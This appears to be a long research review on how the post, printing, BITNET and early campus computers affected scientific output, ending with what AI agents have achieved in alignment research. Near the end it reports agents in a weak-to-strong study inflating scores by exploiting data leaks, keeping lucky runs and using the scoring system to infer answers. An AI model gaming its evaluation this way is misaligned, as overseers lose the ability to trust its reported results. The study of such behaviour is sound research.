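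A simple comparison could reverse cause and effect, because places with promising scientists would attract more letters. The researchers therefore used the family trees of the European aristocracy to find an instrument, something that brings letters to a place but has no other effect on its science. Aristocrats often joined the network through relatives already in it. When a new post road shortened the route between such relatives, more scholarly letters reached the newcomer's home region, whatever the state of science there.

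About three decades after joining, a region had nearly twice as many applied scientists and inventors as it would have otherwise. The delay makes sense if the letters influenced young people who then had to train and establish themselves. Letters about technology and science had the strongest association with later applied scientists, while letters about religion and philosophy had no clear association. These topic results are only correlations.

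The near-doubling starts from a low base of about 0.055 applied scientists per square in a decade, or one for every 18 squares. The instrument is also fairly weak. Its F-statistic, a standard measure of strength, is between 8 and 14 in these regressions, below the threshold of about 16 that the paper uses elsewhere. Weak instruments can give misleading estimates, and the estimates here are about ten times as large as the ordinary correlations. Melillo and colleagues suggest that this gap arises because the surviving letters are a noisy measure of contact, which would make the correlations too small, and because a letter mattered more in places that received few.

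The analysis holds each region's general access to the post constant, so it estimates the effect of contact with scholars, not of postal services. It counts only people notable enough to have an entry in Wikipedia or Wikidata today, so it would miss even a large increase in competent engineers who have since been forgotten.

### Print

The printing press had already made knowledge much cheaper to copy. Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) finds that cities with a press before 1500 grew 60% faster over the following century than otherwise similar cities.

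Printers might have chosen cities with good prospects, so Dittmar uses distance from Mainz as an instrument. Few people knew how to build a press at first, and the technology spread as printers left Mainz to work elsewhere. Cities closer to Mainz tended to get presses earlier, but they had not been growing faster before printing arrived. The results again show a large effect on growth.

But city growth is weak evidence of print's effect on science. Dittmar thinks much of the effect on cities came from commerce, because printers produced hundreds of arithmetic textbooks and manuals for merchants, and ports with presses did especially well. Print probably played a smaller part in spreading industrial techniques, which moved mostly with skilled workers. People kept some techniques secret, so cheap copying could not spread them. For example, the earliest known published description of how to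 cast movable type dates from 1540, about ninety years after the first press.

*New media, firms, ideas, and growth* (Dittmar, 2013) looks more closely at what printers published. It records how many titles more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities produced each year, and on what subjects. As a quasi-experiment, it uses the premature deaths of printers, after which a widow or heir took over the firm. Such deaths are less likely than a printer's choice of city to reflect local prospects. But a list of titles only measures what people could read about a subject, not how much they discovered about it.

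The most direct evidence on science comes from a preliminary paper, *The Economic Origins of Modern Science* (Dittmar, 2019). After printing spread, professors' pay rose relative to skilled workers' wages, and science professors gained the most. Universities devoted a larger share of their courses to science, and more graduates went into scientific careers. Scientific activity and invention also began to grow across cities, particularly where printing coincided with universities and political competition, which suggests that print and universities were complements.

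These outcomes mostly measure how many people worked in science and how well it paid. If print brought more people into science, total output could have grown even if no individual scientist worked any faster. Pay and course lists cannot show whether individual scientists worked faster, which matters a great deal for determining which stage limits research.

### When exchange breaks down

If access to other people's results limits research, losing it should reduce what scientists produce. The First World War provided a test because it cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, and afterwards a boycott kept scientists from Germany and its wartime allies out of much international cooperation. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, find that scientists cited recent foreign research less after 1914.

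They then compare scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research at home. The war disrupted both groups, but the first lost access to more of the research it had been building on. After 1914, scientists in the first group published fewer papers in top journals and produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations than those in the second. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents. These drops in output were largest among scientists who had depended on the very best foreign research.

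Unlike the postal studies, this one measures what individual scientists produced, and it suggests that even excellent researchers produce less when they cannot follow the latest work. But it studies the loss of access that scientists already had. Better access than usual might not raise output as much as losing access lowered it, since other stages of research could then become the limit. Early computer networks such as BITNET, which connected universities in the 1980s, allow a more direct test of whether better access raises output.

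## What did early computer networks do for scientists' output?

BITNET, an e-mail network that spread through American universities in the 1980s, led researchers to write more papers with colleagues at other universities. It also seems to have helped some scientists publish more, especially women and those at universities just below the top. It is less clear whether the average scientist's output rose, because two versions of the largest study have different results.

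Ira Fuchs at the City University of New York and Greydon Freeman at Yale started BITNET in 1981 by connecting their universities' computers. Members could exchange e-mail, data files and programs, and join mailing lists on almost 3,000 topics. Organic chemists, for example, had a list for circulating papers and finding collaborators. BITNET mainly made writing to someone and sending them data quick and cheap, since it had no web pages or video calls.

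To join BITNET, a university leased a phone line to an existing member, let later members connect through its computer, and contributed some storage and processing power. *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) counts 3 US universities on the network in 1981, 133 in 1985 and 365 in 1990. Members left as the internet grew, and BITNET closed in 1996.

### Why the timing helps

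Collaboration among scientists was already growing before BITNET. *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2009) cites an analysis of 13 million papers in which the average number of authors rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000.

But universities joined in different years, and the dates are on record, so economists can use difference-in-differences to separate the network's effect from this trend. The directors of university computing centres, not individual scientists, decided when to join, which makes it less likely that a university joined because its researchers were about to publish more.

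The timing was still not random. Almost all of the top 25 universities joined within about five years, but only half of those outside the top 50 had joined by the end of the decade. Some universities may also have joined as part of a wider effort to improve their research, so it matters whether their output was already growing faster than other universities' before they joined.

### Who wrote papers together

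Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, collected 16,495 papers that seven electrical engineering journals published between 1981 and 1991. For every possible pair among 270 US universities, they recorded whether researchers from both had written a paper together in each year. Their model is

chance of a joint paper = β × (both connected) + φ + μ + controls

Here φ is a fixed effect for each pair of universities, and μ is a fixed effect for each year. The controls include each pair's spending on electrical engineering research and the number of doctorates it awarded.

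The estimate of β is about 0.00067, or one more pair writing a paper together each year for every 1,500 connected pairs. The number is small because collaboration between any two universities was rare, with only 383 of the 36,315 possible pairs publishing together in these journals during the 11 years. Agrawal and Goldfarb put the increase at about 40%, or 50% without the controls. An earlier draft of *Restructuring Research*, with 289 universities, put it at 85%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

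Collaboration between two universities started to rise the year after both had joined the network, and rose much more in the second and third years. It did not rise in the years before both had joined, or when only one had, as one would expect of a tool that needs someone at the other end. Both checks suggest that the network itself caused the increase.

Only some pairs of universities clearly gained. Agrawal and Goldfarb divide the universities into three tiers of 90 by how much money they had received from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research. The chance of a joint paper rose by 133% between top-tier and middle-tier universities, but it did not rise significantly between two top-tier universities or for any pair that included a bottom-tier one. Among the top-middle pairs, the effect was more than six times as large for universities less than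 100 km apart as for those 100 to 500 km apart. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University, both in the Boston area, are one of the closer pairs. These details rest on little data, since only 89 top-middle pairs ever published together.

Like the Penny Post, e-mail saved the most on distant contact, so the large gains among neighbours are surprising. Agrawal and Goldfarb explain them by arguing that e-mail works best as an addition to meetings. People who often see each other come up with ideas together and can then use the network to carry them out. In a sample of 163 collaborations, many of the researchers had previously worked at the same institution, usually as professor and student.

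Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the middle tier gained through a division of labour. Researchers at a top university could win the grants, run expensive equipment such as lasers and send the data to colleagues elsewhere for analysis. This would have eased the analysis stage by moving it to people with time to do it. But the study's data list only each paper's authors, so they can't show how the work was divided.

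The study also cannot show that engineers produced more research. The seven journals published about 1,500 papers a year on average, and that number did not depend on how much engineers wrote. If BITNET had doubled every engineer's output, the journals would have rejected more papers and the total would have stayed about the same. Middle-tier universities each published about 0.23 more papers per year after joining, but this estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and in a fixed set of journals the extra papers would mostly have displaced papers by other researchers. Agrawal and Goldfarb write that they cannot tell whether BITNET raised overall productivity.

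### Which scientists published more

Ding and colleagues followed 3,771 life scientists at 430 US institutions between 1969 and 1993. For each year, they counted each scientist's papers and new co-authors. They did not limit the count to a few journals, so total output in their data could rise. They also recorded the average impact factor of the journals that published the papers. A journal's impact factor measures how often other articles cite its articles.

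Ding and colleagues' main models compare scientists with and without access to BITNET, rather than the same scientist before and after it arrived. They adjust for the year and for differences in field, experience, publication record and employer's rank. This is less convincing than difference-in-differences, because scientists with access may have differed in ways that the data don't record. Ding and colleagues report largely similar results from models that follow individuals over time. Scientists count as having access from the year after their university joined, even if they never used the network. If many did not, the effect on actual users would be larger than the estimates.

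Scientists with access to BITNET published about 3% more papers on average, which could easily be chance. Women with access published about 13% more, while men published about 2% more, which is not a significant difference. At the sample's average of 1.6 papers a year, 13% is about one extra paper every five years. Women also gained more new co-authors than men, but their papers did not appear in journals with higher impact factors. Ding and colleagues think e-mail was especially useful to women because they were less free to move for work.

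The study also divides scientists by their university's rank and by years since their PhD. This table shows the estimated effects of BITNET, converted to percentages, with an asterisk for those significant at the 5% level.

| Group | Papers per year | Journal impact factor | New co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25 universities | +1% | +11%* | +4% |
| Ranked 26–50 | +18%* | +4% | +13%* |
| Outside the top 50 | +6% | −5%* | +7% |
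| 1–4 years since PhD | +2% | +11%* | +23%* |
| 5–8 years | +6% | −3% | +14%* |
| 9–14 years | +16%* | −4% | +15%* |
| 15–20 years | −4% | −10%* | −5% |
| 21–26 years | −17%* | −17%* | −17%* |

The estimate that e-mail made senior scientists write 17% fewer papers probably reflects how the models are built rather than a real effect. To isolate the effect of BITNET on senior scientists, a model needs one term for being senior and another for being senior with access. Ding and colleagues include both kinds of term for gender, but they leave out the first for career stage and university rank, so those estimates mix the effect of the network with differences that existed without it. In the models that do not split the effect by career stage, the most senior scientists published about 21% less than new PhDs, regardless of access.

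This problem affects the journal results most. BITNET appears to have raised the average impact factor of the journals where scientists published by 11% at the top 25 universities and lowered it by 5% outside the top 50, which leaves the second group about 15% behind the first. But that gap is also about 15% in the models that do not split the effect by rank, so BITNET may have had no effect on where scientists published.

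The same problem could account for most of the extra papers by scientists 9–14 years past their PhD, who published about 13% more than new PhDs anyway. The increase at universities ranked 26–50 is more believable, because scientists there otherwise published less than 5% more than those at the top 25. The problem also doesn't easily explain new PhDs' extra co-authors, since new PhDs otherwise gained fewer new co-authors than scientists a few years older.

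The same four researchers published a revised version, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns* (2010), with a smaller sample of 3,114 scientists at 314 institutions. This time, access to BITNET had a positive effect on scientists' productivity overall. Women and scientists outside elite institutions again gained more than others, so these differences are more robust than the average effect.

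### More patents, fewer citations for each

Wernsdorf and colleagues compare each university that joined BITNET with universities that joined later, counting university-owned patents by inventors living within 15 miles. Before joining, the two groups had similar patenting trends. Afterwards, the universities that had joined gained about 0.3 more patents a year per 100,000 local people than the others.

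Universities averaged only about 0.4 patents per 100,000 people in the year before they joined, so an increase of 0.3 is large. It equals 34% of the average at these universities after they joined. But many universities had almost no patents, so averages like this are sensitive to a few productive universities. When Wernsdorf and colleagues use a Poisson model, which estimates proportional changes, the increase is only about 11%.

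Most of the extra patents came from new collaborations. Teams with at least one new member account for 0.18 of the 0.3, while established teams account for 0.05 and inventors working alone for 0.07. Nearly all the extra patents cited scientific articles or cited other patents that did. This makes sense because BITNET's users were scientists.

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 also gave American universities a reason to patent more, by letting them own inventions from federally funded research. Many then set up offices to license their patents. The effect of BITNET also appears at universities without such an office, so the new law probably doesn't explain it. Inventors at companies with no university connection did not clearly patent more, which is consistent with the network causing the increase. But that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one at universities.

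After universities joined BITNET, their average patent became less influential, receiving about 13% fewer citations from other patents within five years. The average can fall without anyone's work getting worse. Suppose a region produces 100 patents with 4 citations each, and better communication leads to 30 more with 2 citations each. Total citations rise from 400 to 460, but the average falls from 4 to about 3.5. In the BITNET study, total citations also rose, by 1.4 per 100,000 people. Wernsdorf and colleagues conclude that the extra patents were of somewhat lower quality.

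The numbers do not fit this explanation well. The 1.4 extra citations and 0.3 extra patents work out to almost 5 citations per extra patent, while the average patent had received about 4 before BITNET. Average citations can still fall because that average gives a university with one patent as much weight as a university with fifty, whereas productive universities dominate the totals. The fall is also only half as large when the comparison uses only universities that joined after the study period. Patents at a typical university probably received fewer citations on average, but the extra patents were not necessarily the weak ones.

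The evidence on novelty is mixed too. The increase came almost entirely from patents containing words new to US patents or at least to the region, but the wording of science-based patents became more similar to that of earlier patents. Wernsdorf and colleagues think the extra patents may have been less novel than the average science-based patent.

### Inventors in companies

Companies adopted the internet mostly in the 1990s. *From Wires to Partners* (Forman and van Zeebroeck, 2012) finds that companies with basic internet access produced more patents by teams whose members worked in different places. It finds no such increase in patents by single inventors, and no sign that individual inventors became more productive.

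Wernsdorf and colleagues suggest that their result differs because communication costs fell further when universities joined BITNET than when companies adopted the internet a decade later. Company inventors may also have had less need for new collaborators because they already had colleagues whose job was to work with them. In either case, people changed whom they worked with but did not produce more.

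### Collaboration and output

More collaboration can also raise each scientist's paper count without raising total output. If two scientists who each write one paper a year alone start writing both papers together, each is credited with two papers a year, but they still produce two in total. Ding and colleagues count every paper in full for each scientist, so part of the 13% gain for women could come from shared authorship. Wernsdorf and colleagues avoid this by dividing each patent equally among its inventors, so their increase is better evidence that people produced more.

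*Communication costs in science* (Goldstein, 2024) found almost the opposite pattern from the BITNET studies in NSFNET, a network that the NSF established in 1985 to connect five supercomputers and then extended to universities. After top US research universities joined, their citations per paper rose by about 10%, but their researchers collaborated with other institutions about as often as before.

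The results on collaboration may be compatible, because Agrawal and Goldfarb also found no significant increase in collaboration between top-tier universities. Middle-tier universities gained the most from BITNET, and a sample of top research universities would leave many of them out.

The results on quality are harder to reconcile. The quality of papers and patents could move in opposite directions. Citations could also rise just because a network makes other people's papers easier to find, as with Victorian scientists after the Penny Post. Goldstein found that papers received more citations from within their own discipline and fewer from other disciplines. Researchers may have been doing better specialised work, or they may have been following their own field more closely and others less.

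The studies also conflict on location. In Agrawal and Goldfarb's study, middle-tier universities gained most when a top university was nearby, which mainly happens in big cities. In Wernsdorf and colleagues' study, universities outside urban areas gained 0.58 patents per 100,000 people, compared with 0.05 in urban areas. This is partly because one extra patent raises the rate much more in a small college town than in a large city. But the effect outside urban areas was also larger relative to those universities' usual number of patents. Engineers who share equipment may need to meet, while inventors in a small town may only need to find someone with the right expertise.

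In most of these studies, the scientists who gained were those whose circumstances made it harder to work with others, such as women who were less free to move and people at universities with fewer colleagues in their field. A study of economists by Kim, Morse and Zingales, which Agrawal and Goldfarb cite, fits this pattern. Working at an elite university made economists more productive in the 1970s, but that advantage had disappeared by the 1990s. Many other things changed over those decades, so networks may be only part of the reason.

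Scientists at the top 25 universities published hardly any more after BITNET arrived. They already had good colleagues nearby, so communication probably didn't limit their output. They may have been short of equipment, funding or time, but none of these studies measured which.

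## Do these findings carry over to AI that does research?

The history of research tools supports the general prediction that when AI makes a stage of research easier, output will rise most among the people whom that stage was holding back. But it is a poor guide to how much AI would speed up research, and it contains almost no direct evidence on verification or comprehension.

### From an effect to a limiting stage

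The studies of cheap post and BITNET rely on similar reasoning. In each case, a technology made one stage of research easier for some scientists than for others. The output of the scientists it helped more then rose by more, so that stage must have been limiting them at the time. To apply this reasoning to AI, we need to know which stages AI makes easier and whether those stages limit anyone today.

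The size of the increase can also show how much of the total time a stage used to take. Under Amdahl's law, if a stage becomes almost instantaneous and output rises by 15%, the stage must have taken about 13% of the time before (1 − 1/1.15). But this calculation requires knowing how much faster the stage became, and most of the studies record only when the technology arrived.

A finding of no effect is harder to interpret. BITNET hardly changed output at the top 25 universities, perhaps because communication wasn't limiting scientists there, or because too few of them used the network for a difference to appear.

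A gain for one group over another also doesn't necessarily speed up science as a whole. Suppose two universities each publish 100 papers a year in journals with a fixed number of pages. One gets a new network and publishes 110 papers, which leaves room for only 90 from the other. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 20 papers, although the total is still 200. The method can also understate the benefit if the second university learns from the first one's extra work and improves too.

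Even a real increase in papers may not mean an increase in knowledge, because a paper can be wrong or trivial and still be cited. None of the studies recorded how long scientists spent checking results or whether readers understood them. Women with access to BITNET published 13% more, so checking evidently didn't prevent the extra papers, but we can't tell whether the authors checked them as carefully as before. Where output didn't rise, slow checking is only one possible reason.

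### Linking people and adding workers

The postal service and BITNET connected people, who could check and understand results as well as supply ideas. AI agents do research themselves, so adding one may produce many more ideas without adding anyone who understands them.

One reply is that letters and agents both bring more ideas and drafts to stages of research that people still have to carry out. A Victorian scientist who got twice as much mail had to read it, and an alignment researcher who gets twice as many reports from agents has to read those. The comparison is useful only as long as people, rather than agents, do the checking and deciding.

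In Jones's model, a "machine" can be either an older tool, such as a microscope, or an AI system. If machines become slightly better at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up in proportion to their share of research spending. With a share of 20%, machines that are 1% better make progress 0.2% faster. If tasks are complements, that share shrinks as the machines improve, so each further improvement helps less. In the model, AI therefore differs from a microscope mainly in how many tasks it can take over. Historical tools are a reasonable guide to what happens when machines get better at a few tasks, but not when they take over most of them.

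### Computers on campus

The closest historical comparison is with the first university computers, because they did part of the research. *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) studies 184 American research universities that installed their first digital computers between 1951 and 1969. Similar universities often got them years apart, mostly because of the cost. New York University installed a UNIVAC I in 1952, while the University of Chicago did not get one until 1958, when the manufacturer donated it. Remote access was poor until the late 1960s, so scientists could generally use only their own university's machine.

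Some subjects needed computers much more than others. Aldighieri and Malpassi measured this need before computers existed by searching papers from 1940–1944 for references to calculation by hand, mechanical calculators and classical numerical methods. They then split the subfields within each broad area of science into a more numerical and a less numerical half.

This allowed them to use a triple-difference design, which adds a comparison between subjects to the comparison between universities. Suppose that after a university installs a computer, its numerical subfields go from 100 papers to 140 and its other subfields go from 100 to 120. Over the same years, a university without a computer goes from 100 to 115 in numerical subfields and from 100 to 110 in the others. The estimated effect is

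(40 − 20) − (15 − 10) = 15 papers

A grant that helped every department at a university equally would cancel out. The design would still be misleading if universities that got computers early also got extra money specifically for their numerical subjects, which is possible given how much the government spent on science during the Cold War.

Ten years after installation, numerical subfields had gained this much relative to the others:

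| Area | Papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | +15% | +22% |
| Social sciences | +10% | +32% |
| Life and health sciences | Unclear | Unclear |

In biology and medicine, calculation in the early 1940s was a poor predictor of who would later use computers, so the design had little power to detect an effect. The unclear results therefore do not show that computers were useless in those fields.

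The triple difference can't show whether numerical subfields grew or the others shrank, so Aldighieri and Malpassi also compare universities one subfield at a time, within the physical and social sciences. Papers increased by about 31% in highly numerical subfields (near the 90th percentile) and 17% in the least numerical ones (near the 10th). Citations per paper rose by 51% and 24%, respectively. Since both groups grew, computers do not seem to have simply drawn effort away from less numerical subjects.

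The 17% gain is suspicious, however, because these subfields had the least use for a computer. Computers may have helped them indirectly, or the universities may have been expanding anyway. If expansion explains the whole 17%, the computer's effect in highly numerical subfields was only about 12% (1.31/1.17), close to the triple-difference estimates.

These numbers are small compared with the improvement in computers, which performed about 100,000 times as many calculations per second in 1970 as in 1945. If we assume that calculation came to take no time, Amdahl's law implies that it had previously taken up between about 11% and 24% of the work in highly numerical subfields. This estimate is rough, partly because the number of authors in numerical subfields also grew, which accounts for some of the extra papers. Amdahl's law also assumes that scientists kept doing the same work, but much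 of what they did with computers had been impossible by hand.

Weather forecasting is the clearest example. Lewis Fry Richardson described how to calculate a forecast in 1922, but nobody made the method practical until a team used a digital computer in 1950. Aldighieri and Malpassi find signs of the same pattern across science. Papers that mention computers cite recent work alongside some unusually old work, which had often gone largely unnoticed. They also receive about 20% more citations than other papers, after adjusting for author and topic. Scientists seem to have had a stock of good ideas that were impractical until computers could do the arithmetic.

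This would explain why the gains arrived within years. Businesses waited longer for gains from computers. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains appeared only in the late 1990s. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, expects biomedical research to be similarly slow to benefit from AI. AI helps with reading, hypotheses and analysis, but projects still wait 12–18 months for a grant, and many more months for ethics approvals or for mice to breed. Blekhman cites Capable, a company that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. To do this, it built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

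The two precedents are compatible if how quickly a new tool brings gains depends on whether it eases the limiting stage. Blekhman's list of delays fits much of alignment research poorly, since experiments on AI models need no mice or patients. But alignment research may still be slow at other stages.

A 1960s computer carried out steps that a person had specified, and that person usually knew what the output was supposed to represent. An AI agent may choose the steps itself, so someone has to judge both whether the steps were sensible and whether the agent carried them out correctly.

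### More papers and the same progress

The number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015. In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress over the same period was flat or slowing. They call this gap the production-progress paradox and expect AI to widen it. They compare producing papers faster to adding lanes to a road when a toll booth is causing the delay.

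The findings draw on several measures of progress. In one survey, scientists compared pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries and rated those from the 1980s as about as important as those from much earlier decades, even though funding and staff had grown enormously. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* reports that nearly 90% of Nobel Prizes before the 1970s went to work published in the previous 20 years, compared with about half today. The variety of phrases in paper titles, a rough measure of how many ideas scientists are exploring, has fallen since about 2005.

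Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that all of these measures have problems. Prize committees may be taking longer to recognise important work. Another measure counts a paper as "disruptive" if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, but changes in citation habits can affect this score. By this measure, AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that led to a Nobel Prize, was not disruptive. The evidence is fairly convincing that progress has not kept pace with the number of papers, but it is much less clear that progress has slowed in absolute terms.

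The cause is even less certain. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that publishing more papers can itself slow science, because no scientist can read them all. Readers then rely on papers that are already famous, and authors learn that unusual work is likely to go unnoticed. They cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans, which found that the most-cited papers stay the most cited for longer in larger fields. If this explanation is right, reading is a limiting stage, and extra papers make the bottleneck worse. But large fields are often also old, and their remaining problems may be harder. In that case, progress might have slowed even more without the extra papers.

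According to Clancy's review, the number of papers per author barely changed during the 20th century, so most of the growth in papers came from having more scientists. The paradox is therefore mainly evidence about adding researchers, which makes it more relevant to large numbers of AI agents than to a tool that helps each scientist work faster.

A reader objected that the essay discusses systems like those of July 2025, while the AI leaders it responds to were predicting what much more capable systems would do. This is a good objection to the parts about AI's errors. The argument about attention also applies to more capable systems, as long as people still have to read the results and choose what to build on. It would fail if AI could do both well.

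### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Progress could also lag behind effort because each new discovery takes more work than the last. Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measure this by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

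Their best-known case is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That pace held from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end it took 18 times as many researchers as at the start. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed somewhat. Research productivity, as they define it, has fallen by a factor of 41, or by half every 13 years. They find similar declines in research productivity for crop yields, medicine and most of the companies they studied.

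To describe how quickly research gets harder, they use the equation

growth rate = α × A^(−β) × S

where A is the level of the technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. A higher β means that each advance makes the next one harder to achieve. If AI permanently multiplied effort by 10, the equation implies that A would eventually be 10^(1/β) times as high as it would otherwise have been. With their estimate of 3.4 for the whole economy, that is about twice as high. With their estimate of 0.2 for computer chips, it is 100,000 times as high, which is hard to take seriously as a forecast. Almost everything depends on β, and they have no estimate for anything like alignment research. Young fields may even move the other way for a while, since research productivity in some of their cancer data rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell.

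Some critics dispute the choice of measure. Clancy gives the example of American corn yields, which rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year between 1980 and 2008, while research effort stayed roughly constant. Because yields rose from about 100 bushels to 150, the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1%. Research therefore became less productive by Bloom and colleagues' measure, though it was as productive as ever if measured in bushels added per year. Bloom and colleagues accept that a question about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve would have been a more accurate title.

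A second objection is that growth depends on more than ideas. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, gives a hypothetical example in which researchers keep breeding better seeds but farmers don't buy them. Yields would stagnate, and Bloom and colleagues' method would measure this as a fall in the researchers' productivity.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separates ideas from growth by counting patents at American companies. Patents per dollar of research spending have risen since 1977. A 10% increase in a company's research spending came with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.7% more in the mid-2010s. Companies with more new patents also grew faster, and this link did not weaken, but the growth that patents did not account for declined. These estimates are not causal. Patents also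 cover only some ideas, so the most important ideas could still be getting harder to find.

According to the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, the economy needs a vast number of AIs doing research if Bloom and colleagues are right that the problem is lower gains per researcher. But if Fort and colleagues are right, the group says, many of the extra ideas could run into obstacles outside research. For alignment, the equivalent obstacle would be that no developer adopts a safety method that works.

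### Which predictions for AI have support

The best-supported prediction is that AI's benefits will be uneven. Campus computers helped most in subjects that relied on calculation, and BITNET helped most where scientists had few colleagues to work with. These results, which come from different technologies and research designs, suggest that agents will help an alignment team that is short of programmers more than one that is short of chips or of people to judge results.

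The evidence is also fairly good that a huge improvement at one stage would produce a much smaller one overall. But it comes from tools that did only a few tasks, so it does not rule out a large speed-up from agents that can do most of the research cycle.

There is less support for expecting the benefits to arrive quickly. Campus computers brought quick benefits, apparently because scientists had a backlog of problems they already knew how to approach. Leike's view that alignment has more promising projects than people to work on them suggests a similar backlog, but researchers may not yet know how to carry out those projects.

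Agents may also change which questions researchers study. After universities installed computers, a larger share of their research went to simulation and methods, and a smaller share to empirical work. Alignment research could similarly shift towards problems that agents can score automatically, though this prediction rests on a single historical study. More data support the prediction that papers will multiply faster than progress, but those data cannot separate the effect of too many papers from that of harder problems.

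History provides no real test of whether verification, review or comprehension would limit automated alignment research, because no earlier technology did enough of the checking or judging. Amdahl's law makes such a limit plausible, but AI agents might speed up those stages too.

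## What have AI agents achieved in alignment research so far?

AI agents have made progress on alignment problems where a program can score each attempt. On open research questions, they have handled the engineering but have not yet written a paper that experts would accept. The clearest evidence comes from two studies at Anthropic and two outside tests, all from 2026.

Both Anthropic studies used outcome-gradable tasks, in which people agree on a measure of success beforehand and a program applies it. This lets an agent try a method, see its score and choose what to try next without waiting for a person, but most alignment research today does not work this way.

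### Learning from a weaker teacher

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them using judgements that are sometimes wrong. Researchers can study a small version of this problem now by using a weak model, in place of people, to train a stronger one.

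In the main task, a model reads two replies to a user and predicts which one people preferred. The weak model first learns the task from correct answers. It then labels new examples, making many mistakes, and the strong model trains on those labels. If the strong model only learned to copy the labels, it would copy the mistakes too. But it may already have learned enough to do better, and the problem is to find a training method that makes it use what it has learned.

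The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student accuracy of 65% gives a PGR of 0.25, and a student accuracy of 80% gives a PGR of 1.

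Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. They then started nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in its own computing environment, but all nine could post findings to a shared forum and copy one another's code. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days. They worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

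Many of their methods were simple. One trained the student on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another reached 0.75 by keeping only the examples whose labels best matched how the strong model internally groups similar text. The researchers had expected many of the successful directions to fail.

The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 exaggerates the agents' advantage. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also had more time, since two people working eight-hour days for a week put in only 112 hours. And the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 comes from selecting answers that happened to do well on that test. Even so, most earlier methods scored only about 0.2, so the agents probably found a better method at a price many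 research groups could afford.

The agents did better when people gave each one a different starting direction. Nine agents without directions improved more slowly and ended with a lower score, because they soon settled on a few approaches such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. This resembles Trammell's worry that copies of an agent will share blind spots.

The agents made more progress with vague directions than with specific ideas, which Wen and colleagues also tried during development by having Claude write a large pool of them in advance. The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps than when they could choose their own. Agents that could choose tended to start with a quick experiment that used little compute, and ran full training only if it succeeded. These observations come from informal development runs, so they are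 weaker evidence than the comparison of the two teams.

### Would the methods work elsewhere?

A method that works on one dataset may depend on peculiarities of that dataset. To test this, the researchers applied two of the agents' methods to judging solutions to maths and coding problems, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best method worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on code because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

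In a harder test, the team took a method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 and applied it to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which is within the range of chance. The researchers suspect this was partly because they tried only one way of getting the model to reveal its preferences, which the method depends on. They also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data on which the agents found them. One failure doesn't show that such methods never scale up, but it does show that a high PGR on small models doesn't guarantee an improvement in a commercial one.

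The agents also raised their scores in ways that did not solve the problem. They found accidental patterns in the data that revealed the right answers, kept the results of lucky runs, and in some cases used the scoring system to work out answers. The team had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team blocked the earlier ones. The maths and coding tasks were so vulnerable to such tricks that the team kept them out of the main search and used them only to test the finished methods.

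### Ten known failures

The second study covered more problems and had stricter safeguards. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model by retraining it. An earlier title said agents could "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, while the later one limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well.

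The ten failures include sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception under pressure, giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals), and obeying prompt injections (instructions hidden in the material a model is processing). For each failure, a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a small, openly available model for up to 48 hours. Training with each method was limited to about 30 minutes on one chip, so a team could try well over a hundred methods.

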